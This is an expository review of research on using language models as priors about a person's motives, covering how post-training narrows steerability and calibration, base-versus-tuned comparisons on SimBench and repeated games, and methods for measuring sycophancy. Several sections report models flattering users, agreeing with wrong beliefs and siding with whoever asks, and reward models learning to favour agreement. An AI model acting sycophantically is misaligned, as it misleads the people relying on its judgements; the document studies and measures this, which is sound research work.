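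Following an explicit instruction is also easier than learning from evidence. Dierking and colleagues test steerability with instructions such as to prioritize individual autonomy and personal choice. Mara is unlikely to give such an instruction, so an assistant has to infer her priorities from what she says and does. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) defines steerability in a way that is closer to this task. Under its definition, a steerable model keeps a prior over many possible sources of the data it is shown and uses the examples in its prompt to form a well-calibrated posterior. A model that fails the instruction test is a poor candidate for inferring Mara's priorities, but a model that passes may still be unable to infer them.

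### Training toward one side of six cultural disagreements

To find out whether training causes these problems, Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a disagreement and tested them along the way. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas based on six cultural dimensions proposed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede:

- accepting or questioning authority;
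- individual goals or obligations to one's group;
- clear plans or tolerance of uncertainty;
- achievement and status or care and quality of life;
- future benefits or present commitments;
- enjoyment or restraint.

Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as fixing a travel itinerary in advance or leaving it open. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, twelve in all. They held back every question about work or family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

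The researchers ran three tests at each checkpoint. In the default test, they asked a question without specifying a perspective. In the steering test, they described one side and told the model to answer accordingly. In the recognition test, they described one side and asked only which action matched it. They averaged over the two answer orders and counted a question as steerable or recognized only if the model got it right for both sides.

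Supervised fine-tuning had a drastic effect on Llama 3.1, and a short course of further training on recognition questions reversed much of it:

| Measure on held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable toward both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

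The starting default is 50% because the average includes a copy trained toward each side. Steerability fell to 27% after 48 of at least 1,314 training updates. The results were about the same for questions about work and family, which the copies had never trained on, so they had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers.

A model that fails the steering test might be unable to tell which action fits the requested view, or it might know the action and refuse to give it. Most steering failures came with recognition failures, so refusal explains only a small share. The extra training contained no steering instructions, so the recovery supports a link between recognition and steering. But Dierking and colleagues don't claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may help with the other. The recovery also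 varied between copies, and one copy's default fell to 35% on the trained side.

The scoring may make the loss of steerability look more complete than it is. A model that guessed at random would get both sides right on about 25% of questions, while one that always chose the trained side would score zero. A steerability of 0.9% therefore shows that the instructions almost never changed which action the model preferred, but they could still have changed its probabilities. An instruction that cut the probability of the trained option from 0.999 to 0.60 would count as a failure, although it would reduce the odds by a factor of more than 600. Because a prior uses these probabilities, the change in odds would be worth reporting alongside the share of questions that flip.

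The models also followed the requested side better when they wrote their own answers. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and had another model rate each written answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. When told to take the side that training had opposed, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after it. So the trained copies still leaned toward the requested side when they wrote freely, even though they nearly always picked the other side's action from a list. Testing with answer letters alone could therefore underestimate how steerable a model is.

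Another weakness of using answer letters here is that, after SFT, three of the twelve copies put almost none of their probability on the two letters. But six copies kept at least 0.80 on them and had steerability of at most 0.9%, so the collapse in steerability isn't an artifact of renormalizing tiny probabilities. The evidence for the recovery is weaker, because seven copies had less than 0.20 on the letters after recognition training. The other five kept at least 0.50 and averaged 95% steerability.

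Preference tuning produced similar problems, and their severity depended on β. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every setting. The model's steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20. The β = 0.5 run is evidence that a developer can give a model a firm default without making it unresponsive to steering.

To test what happens when raters disagree, the researchers also reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions, then tuned Llama 3.1 using RLHF at β = 1,000. After tuning, the default was on the majority's side for 92% of questions with unanimous labels, 93% with a 75/25 split, and 70% with a 55/45 split.

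The reward models had already lost much of the minority view. After training on the 75/25 labels, they scored the majority's side higher on 83% to 100% of held-out questions, depending on the dimension and topic. They had mostly fit the dissenting labels as exceptions to a general rule. If raters preferred "ease" explanations in a quarter of cases like Mara's, a reward model could likewise learn to score "parents" higher in nearly all of them.

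These runs also show why a paper's β means little without its reward scale. Under the usual model of raters' choices, a 75/25 split should produce a reward gap of 1.1, but these reward models typically learned gaps between 0.03 and 0.26, perhaps because their training was so short. Only the product of β and the gap enters the formula, so a β of 1,000 here doesn't apply a hundred times as much pressure as a β of 10 elsewhere.

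In a smaller experiment, Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT runs with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Training toward one group reduced steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so a fall in steerability doesn't always come with a loss of recognition. The starting model already gave the liberal group's position on 82% of the questions, so it had less steerability to lose.

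All of this training was deliberately one-sided, and each setting had only one run. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant when the experiment began. The results therefore show what sustained training toward one view can do, not how much developers' ordinary post-training narrows the range of answers. Measuring that requires comparing models that developers have released.

### What released models do with evidence about a person

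Sorensen and colleagues made that comparison with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks concern one person at a time. For example, the prompt might contain several of someone's answers to the World Values Survey, and the model has to predict the next one. An assistant would do something similar with a list of Mara's past choices.

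The researchers gave the tuned models an advantage by testing each one with a plain-text prompt format and two chat formats and counting only its best result, while base models received only the plain-text format. Instruction tuning still significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between base and tuned versions, raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in 33 (the published counts add up to 75). Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune these models for.

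The same models kept their general abilities. On eight ordinary capability tests, with examples in the prompt as before, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So tuned models can still use examples to work out what a task requires. They have difficulty with tasks that have no single right answer, where the examples are evidence about a particular person or source.

Accuracy understates the problem for a prior, because it only records whether the model's top answer was correct. These are the results for predicting individuals' World Values Survey answers:

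| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

The loss is the pretraining loss, computed on the person's actual answer. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy by less than two points but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. The base version typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 22%, compared with less than 2% for the tuned version.

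An assistant that needs only the most likely answer would therefore lose little by using the tuned Gemma. But an assistant that updates the model's probabilities with further evidence would lose a great deal, because it would start with a probability near zero for the true answer. The much smaller change in Llama shows that the damage depends on the developer's post-training method, though these comparisons can't isolate which part of the method is responsible.

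Sorensen and colleagues suggest possible causes: tuning may create priors too strong for examples to override, it may overemphasize tasks with one correct answer, or it may overfit to particular benchmarks. The first fits the formula, in which a large β can keep an answer the most probable despite good evidence against it. But most post-trained models in Laubrock's study reacted too strongly to a stated base rate. A designer should therefore check both whether a model responds to evidence and whether it responds by about the right amount.

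A wide range of answers is no use if most of them are worthless. Sorensen and colleagues also set 22 tasks with many valid answers, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted the distinct valid ones. With only a description of the task, base models produced 5.8 on average and tuned models 11.7, because most of the base models' answers were invalid. When the prompt also contained three examples, base models produced 44.2 and tuned models 20.7. A base model's range becomes an advantage only after the prompt has made clear what kind of answer it should give. (The same paper proposes a training method to restore the lost range, as Dierking and colleagues do with *stance-distribution matching*.)

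### When one answer contains several views

Counting different answers can also exaggerate how much tuning removes. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that a tuned model may combine in one response views that a base model spreads across many. Their evidence comes from older models (Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo), but the difference between losing views and combining them still matters when inferring a prior from a model's answers.

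In one study, the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each answered 434 contested yes-or-no questions five times. GPT-4 classified every response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base version's responses were "yes" or "no". The chat version gave far more "both" responses, and its five responses to a question agreed with one another more often. Its responses were about eleven times as long, which left room to discuss more than one position.

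In the terms introduced earlier, the chat model had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism. A researcher who looked only at variation between samples would record a collapse in the range of answers and miss the several perspectives within each response.

Lake and colleagues next checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. On 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, they compared each chat response with five base responses. When a base response contained something the chat response lacked, GPT-4 tended to rate the base response as unhelpful. They concluded that tuning mostly removes poor material, such as irrelevant text, and removes little high-quality material.

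That standard suits a chatbot better than a prior. "She didn't go because she resented her sister for leaving first" might be a very unhelpful reply to someone who asks for career advice, but it still describes a motive that some people have. If tuning filters out such replies because they don't help, the prior loses a real possibility, and this loss looks the same in the ratings as the loss of spam.

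The second half of the study tested whether prompting could make a base model answer like its tuned version. The researchers showed base models a few example questions with answers and added hints about the content of the desired response. The base models' responses then resembled the tuned model's about as closely as the tuned model's responses resembled one another. This suggests that the base model could already produce such answers and that tuning made them more likely. That agrees with the formula, since exp(β × reward) can only reweight answers that already have some probability. The hints make a match easier to achieve than it would be in practice, because a designer who wants a fresh opinion about Mara has no tuned answer to take hints from. The result doesn't show that the tuned model can still do everything the base model could.

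Such a response, like any Overton-pluralistic answer, lists the accounts of Mara's motives that the assistant shouldn't rule out, but doesn't show how common each motive is. The list may be enough if the assistant's next step is to ask Mara which account is true.

Drawing more samples won't recover the proportions if a model gives the same answer every time. It does work for a base model whose answers vary. If the true probability of an answer is 0.60, its observed share among 100 responses that each take one side will usually be within about ten percentage points of that. Five responses, as in Lake and colleagues' study, would be far too few.

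The missing proportions matter less the more the assistant learns about Mara. Suppose 95% of people like her put their parents first, but the assistant sees two motives in a summary and gives them equal weight. Evidence that favours ease by a factor of 3 should raise the probability of "ease first" from 0.05 to about 0.14. The assistant would instead put it at 0.75 and start helping Mara avoid her parents, even though she stayed for them. If the evidence favoured ease by a factor of 1,000, the equal weights would hardly matter, because the assistant would reach 0.999 when the correct answer was 0.98.

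## Testing the prior for sycophancy

Much of what an assistant learns about Mara comes from Mara herself, including her account of why she does things. Sycophancy is shifting an answer toward what the person asking appears to believe or want to hear. If a model is sycophantic and its prompt includes Mara's account, its estimate of her motives will lean toward that account, even when the assistant is using the model only to get a prior.

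### Counting Mara's statement twice

Suppose Mara says she is staying for her parents, and that she is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if she mainly wants to avoid upheaval. With a prior of 0.55, her statement raises the odds that it is true from 1.22 to 3.67, for a posterior of 0.79.

Now suppose her statement was already in the prompt when the assistant asked for a prior, and the model gave 0.80 instead of 0.55. The assistant uses 0.80 as its prior, multiplies the odds of 4 by 3, and gets 0.92. This counts her statement twice and leaves a probability of 0.08 for "ease" when it should be 0.21, so the assistant is more likely to stop asking questions too early.

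The model needn't be sycophantic for this to happen. Its answer of 0.80 is almost exactly what Bayes' rule gives once her statement is known, and the mistake was treating that answer as a prior. A designer could avoid the mistake by keeping the statement out of the prompt, or by leaving it in and using the model's answer as the posterior. The second option only works if the model updates by the right amount. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which models moved further toward users' beliefs than Bayes' rule allows.

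Keeping Mara's view out of the prompt is therefore safer, but it can still get in through the wording of a question ("Why do people like me stay for their parents?") or through a stored profile. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often 14 models endorsed a user's claim that called for correction or qualification. Placing a profile of the user directly before the query raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. Their result suggests that a profile could shift the estimate for Mara even if it doesn't mention her reasons for staying, though they didn't ask models for priors.

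### How training comes to reward agreement

Preference tuning can produce sycophancy if raters favour answers that match their own views, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and tuning then makes the model more likely to give them. The evidence for each step is mixed.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of raters' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

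An effect of that size can still matter after strong tuning. At β = 10, tuning against a reward model that had learned exactly a 56% preference for the agreeing answer would multiply that answer's odds by about 11.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues question whether raters generally prefer agreement. They graded how strongly each answer in three datasets agreed with the user, then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. The difference also depended on who rated the answers. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers,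 and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

Mara's explanation of her refusal is closest to an unverifiable claim about the user's own actions. For such claims, the differences were +8.6, +7.9 and −1.5 points, so two of the datasets would mildly reward a model for accepting her explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement with correct claims can also cause trouble, because a model may learn that agreement in general earns reward.

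The evidence on optimization is also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also sampled many answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The answers chosen this way were less truthful than those chosen when the reward model's prompt included a user explicitly asking for the truth.

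Developers sometimes replace human raters with a language model that follows written criteria, and the criteria can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points relative to suppressing them. But the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

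In 2025 OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o model in response to public concern about sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites this episode as showing the risk of finding such behaviour only after release. A designer who takes priors from a commercial model should repeat any test after each update.

### Separating evidence from flattery

The simplest test is to ask the same question with and without the person's view. For factual questions, a shift toward a wrong view is a fault. Sharma and colleagues added remarks such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure", which reduced accuracy by up to 27% and affected Llama 2 most. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports a later study in which simple statements of opinion led seven model families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

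A shift in an estimate of Mara's motives is harder to judge, because what she says about herself is evidence and ought to change the estimate. The test therefore also needs to vary who is asking. In one set of prompts, Mara describes her situation and asks about it herself. In the other, a stranger gives the same facts and quotes the same words from Mara. These are invented probabilities of "parents" for a sycophantic model:

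| Mara's stated reason | A stranger asks | Mara asks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Her parents | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Her own ease | 0.29 | 0.12 |

Each statement changes the odds by a factor of three when a stranger asks, which is what the evidence warrants, and by a factor of nine when Mara asks. The extra factor of three comes only from who is asking, so it measures sycophancy. It brings the estimate to 0.92, the same figure the assistant reached by counting her statement twice. An assistant that then applied Bayes' rule to her statement again would reach 0.97.

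Comparing odds is better than comparing probabilities, because multiplying the odds by the same factor changes the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. The reversed statement is needed because some models may favour "parents" whenever a prompt mentions them, which would look like agreement if Mara only ever gave that reason. Sharma and colleagues used a similar reversal when they asked assistants for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The feedback was more positive if the user claimed to like the text and more negative if they claimed to dislike it.

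The two statements needn't have equally large effects, even in an ideal model. People are often reluctant to admit to unflattering motives, so Mara saying that she stayed for her own ease might be stronger evidence than her saying that she stayed for her parents. A designer can avoid judging this by attributing the opinion to someone with no additional information. Adding to the prompt that the user has read only this summary and thinks Mara dislikes upheaval shouldn't change the estimate.

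### Agreeing with both sides

Another approach is to describe the same conflict from each side. Suppose Mara's partner wanted to move. Mara asks whether she was wrong to refuse the job, and her partner asks whether it was wrong to press her to take it. A model that tells each of them they did nothing wrong may be siding with whoever asks.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers decide who was at fault. They took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. Their moral sycophancy score is the share of pairs in which the model answers "not at fault" to both versions. Scores averaged 48% across 11 post-trained models and ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.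 GPT-5 scored 22%.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models in spring 2026. They compared the programming interface (API), which developers and most researchers use, with the websites that the public uses:

| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
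| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

We can't tell from the study which features of the websites, such as hidden instructions, caused the differences. But a designer can't assume that a result from testing a model through one channel holds for another.

Flaws in the rewritten posts probably account for some of these scores. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short course project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

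Answering "not at fault" to both versions is also hard to interpret, because a model that rarely blames anyone would do so without trying to please the user. Cheng and colleagues tested a possible remedy that also serves as a partial check. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. If the models had mainly been siding with the user, the scores should have dropped sharply, but GPT-4o's went from 40% to 35%, Llama 3 8B's from 68% to 64% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 67% to 68%.

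Emotional support changed much more. The share of pairs in which the model validated both parties' feelings fell from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama 3.3 70B. So whether the user was involved strongly affected how much emotional support these models gave, but hardly affected their verdicts. Much of the moral sycophancy score may therefore reflect leniency, or a tendency to accept whichever account the prompt contains. Either would still distort a prior by making people's motives look too good, and hiding who is asking wouldn't fix it.

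### What else changes when the narrator changes

Rewriting a story in the third person can change a model's verdict on who was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the same forum and had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter each one in 11 ways while keeping the central conflict. Four other models then judged who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, close to the 8.3% that changed when the models judged the same post again. Edits to the point of view changed 24.3%.

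The 24.3% covers two kinds of rewrite, so it is not a direct measure of siding with the narrator. Third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts. Versions that kept the first person and only removed the forum's conventions, such as its slang for who is at fault, changed 21.3%. Most of the effect may therefore have come from style, or from the instructions, which the researchers adapted to each format. A designer who compares Mara's own account with a stranger's should keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible and run each prompt several times to see how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

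The study also shows that stating a view can move a model away from it. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models 1.9 percentage points more likely to blame the narrator alone. Reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised that likelihood by 4.3 points. A model may treat self-defence as a sign of guilt, so a designer shouldn't assume that the model will always move toward what Mara claims. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* similarly found that moral sycophancy is uneven and depends on context, and that strongly positive inducements sometimes moved a model's ratings away from the user's.

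The form of the answer mattered even more. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict from a list, but in only 9.2% when they received just the story and replied freely. Many of the free replies gave no verdict. Sorting free replies into verdicts is imprecise, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold drop. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss much of the leniency that Mara would meet in conversation.

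### Steadier verdicts that are easier to sway

A model can give the same verdict in every option order and still be sycophantic. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged them in pairs, in both orders. They rewarded the winning arguments, hoping that a model that argued better would also judge better.

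| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model's verdicts were more consistent when the options were swapped, but it was no less likely to side with both parties and was more likely to accept a user's assumptions. A larger Gemma model that rescored the same replies also found more acceptance of the user's framing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may learn to base them on whatever premise is available, which is usually the user's.

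The experiment used only one small model, with a single run of each version of the training. But four worked examples in the prompt produced the same pattern without any training. With examples chosen for the purpose, reversing the options changed only 2.1% of verdicts and moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%, yet the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. Designers still need to check for option-order bias, but passing that check shouldn't reassure them about sycophancy.

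### Do base models escape?

A base model has not been trained on raters' approval, but it may still follow Mara's stated view because it continues text in the voice of its prompt. If the prompt is a diary entry in which she writes that she is staying for her parents, the next sentence will probably agree, since people seldom contradict themselves within a paragraph. If the model then gives "parents" a high probability, it is predicting what Mara would write next, which may not be her real motive.

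To test whether the model is treating Mara's statement as evidence or being sycophantic, a designer can keep the statement and change who writes next. The next writer could be Mara, a forum reader replying to her, or a biographer who later interviewed everyone involved. If "parents" is much more probable when Mara writes than when either of the others does, the model is mostly keeping to her voice. If it is equally probable for all three writers, the model is treating her statement as evidence, and the designer can check whether the statement changes the odds by about the right factor.

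A base model imitating a forum reader may flatter less than a post-trained model. On the open-ended requests for advice in *ELEPHANT*, human replies validated the asker's feelings 22% of the time, compared with 72% for post-trained models. A base model that predicts human replies well should be closer to the human rate. But people also accepted the asker's framing 60% of the time, so a base model would probably learn to do that too. A prompt formatted as a chat may also lead recent base models to reply like assistants, because they have trained on text written by assistants.

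Neither *ELEPHANT* nor *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* tested base models, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that their findings may not apply to base models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports results for a model called "Base", but this is the instruction-tuned model before the extra training.

The matched comparisons described earlier provide only indirect evidence on this question. Loaded wording swayed the base versions of Llama 2 more than the RLHF versions, so skipping preference tuning doesn't protect a model from leading questions. Most of Laubrock's post-trained models overreacted to a stated base rate, so a post-trained model might overreact to Mara's statement simply because it overreacts to information in general. In that case, its estimate would move too far even when a stranger asks, so a designer should give both sets of prompts, in the same plain-text format, to the base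 model and its post-trained version.

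## Comparing both kinds of model with human data

A model can pass every test for noise, narrowing and sycophancy and still be wrong about people, so researchers also compare its estimates with what people answered or did. The largest comparisons seem to disagree. Post-trained models do better on a broad benchmark of surveys and experiments, but base models predict people much better in repeated games. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers got predictions from the models and what they asked them to predict.

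### The SimBench score

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers into one multiple-choice benchmark. It includes opinion surveys from several continents, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. Each prompt describes the group that answered the question, such as American workers on an online task platform, and the model predicts what share of the group chose each option. The researchers tested 45 models, none newer than spring 2025.

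The score compares each model with a uniform guess, using total variation distance (TV):

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform))

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse than a uniform guess scores below zero. If people split 92/8 and a model predicts 65/35, the model's distance from the human split is 0.27, the uniform guess's distance is 0.42, and the score is about 36. When people split evenly, the uniform guess's distance is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so Hu and colleagues instead divide by the uniform guess's average distance across the whole dataset.

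The score doesn't show whether a model is too cautious or too confident as a prior. Under the simple formula, predictions of 54/46 (too cautious) and 66/34 (too confident) both score 40 on a 60/40 question.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a post-trained model, scored highest, at 40.80. The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored 15.90, and ten models scored below zero. Reasoning before answering didn't help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with a reasoning budget, at 39.46.

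### Two kinds of model, read in two ways

The gap between 40.80 and 15.90 isn't a measure of what post-training does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has no public base version, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of its lead comes from post-training and how much from its size or pretraining text. Models with a public base version give a more mixed picture:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
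| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.53 | 18.33 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |

Tuning raised the scores of most models with more than about 10 billion parameters and lowered those of most smaller ones.

Even these pairs differ in more than their training. Hu and colleagues prompted base models to answer as the group and pick one option, then read the distribution from the token probabilities. They asked tuned models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, which produces a verbalized distribution. They had good reason to use a different method, because every tuned model they tried did much worse when read by token probability, and many scored far below zero.

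The benchmark therefore compares base models read by token probability with tuned models that state percentages. In practice, a large tuned model used this way usually beats its own base version. This doesn't show that the tuned model has learned more about people, since nobody asked the base models for percentages. The published procedure also doesn't mention averaging over option orders, and a preference for particular letters would distort token probabilities more than stated percentages. A designer who reads a tuned model's prior for Mara from the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B" shouldn't expect it to perform as SimBench's tuned models did.

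### Where people disagree, tuning helps less

Hu and colleagues next grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers and used 13 matched pairs to measure how much tuning changed the score in each group. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (correlation −0.942) and vanished near an entropy of 0.8, above which tuning made predictions worse. They call this the alignment-simulation tradeoff.

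A 60/40 question like Mara's has an entropy of 0.97, so it belongs where the base models did better. But that doesn't mean a base model knows more about such questions. Suppose a dataset has one 60/40 question and one 92/8 question, so that the average uniform distance is 0.26. The two crude models from the earlier discussion of noise would score as follows:

| People's answers | 50/50 model | 95/5 model |
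|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 62 | −35 |
| 92/8 | −62 | 88 |

Replacing a model that has no information with one that always gives the majority's answer a 95% probability produces the same tradeoff. Most of the larger real base models score above zero, so they do better than the model with no information, but evenly spread answers probably explain part of base models' lead on divisive questions.

The correlation appears to describe group averages, so it also makes the relation look tighter than it is for any single question. Hu and colleagues used the dataset, the model, and human entropy to predict the distance between model and people on individual questions, and the three together explained only 17% of the variation.

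If tuning hurts on divisive questions, why do tuned models lead overall? Hu and colleagues answer with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into a part that works through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. The treatment is instruction tuning and the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's own prediction. They fitted two regressions, where "tuned" is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model:

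model entropy = a × tuned + controls

score = c × tuned + b × model entropy + controls

The analysis controls for human entropy, model family and dataset. Tuning lowered the model's entropy by 0.11 (a = −0.11), and each additional unit of entropy was associated with a gain of 15.60 points (b). The indirect effect is the product of the two, a loss of 1.74 points when calculated from unrounded values. The direct effect (c) was a gain of 6.46 points, so the total effect was a gain of 4.72 points.

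Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect, c, mainly to better instruction-following. However, c includes everything that distinguishes the tuned models except their entropy, including the fact that they stated percentages. The regressions can't separate the benefit of tuning from the benefit of asking for percentages, which may be large given how badly tuned models did when measured by token probability. The indirect effect reflects the average harm from overconfidence across all the questions, but lower entropy should help on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

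### Unflattering traits and particular groups

In SimBench, the five best models, all post-trained, predicted answers to opinion surveys fairly well but did worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about belief in conspiracies and about Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for one's own benefit. Hu and colleagues suspect that training against such attitudes makes a model worse at predicting people who hold them. The breakdown by dataset leaves out base models, so it can't confirm this. Still, a designer should be wary of relying on a post-trained model to estimate how many people act from spite or self-interest.

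The models also did worse when the prompt named a particular group. The average loss was 9.91 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 4.97 for political groups, compared with 1.24 for men or women. The benchmark deliberately uses questions on which groups differ, so these losses are probably close to a worst case. The models therefore do least well at adjustments like the one in the earlier example, where the estimate for Mara changes because she is religious.

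### Ten thousand decisions in games

Surveys ask each person a question once. Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when people's choices depend on what someone else did earlier. They compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions from four kinds of game:

- Bargaining: two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with delay.
- Persuasion: over 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale describes products, and the buyer decides whether to believe the description and buy.
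- Negotiation: a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to trade with someone else.
- Repeated matrix games: players choose between two actions for 10 rounds, for example whether to cooperate or betray the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each prompt contained the rules and the history so far, and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to the words for each decision. In each comparison, the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did counted as the better predictor. For contrast, the researchers ran the same test on matrix games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

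| Setting | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the multi-round games, base models matched the human data better than their tuned versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. Prompt format doesn't explain this, because base models still did better about five times as often as tuned models when both got plain text, and also when both got the tuned model's chat format, which the base model had never been trained to use. When the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do, base models still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. The advantage was larger among bigger models. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters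 and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

In three of the multi-round games, tuned models won most of the first-round comparisons. The result was clear in bargaining (61 to 32), but the margins in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23) could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, base models led the comparisons in all three games by wide margins, such as 82 to 4 in bargaining.

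### Norms or neglected history?

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a *normative bias*, a shift toward behaviour that people endorse, such as fairness and cooperation. This improves predictions when people behave roughly as a textbook recommends and worsens them when people bluff or take revenge. The one-shot games offer some direct support, since human choices there correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a standard solution in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Tuned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average and base models' at 0.28. Tuning can't simply have destroyed the models' information about people, because the tuned versions would then have predicted worse than the base models everywhere.

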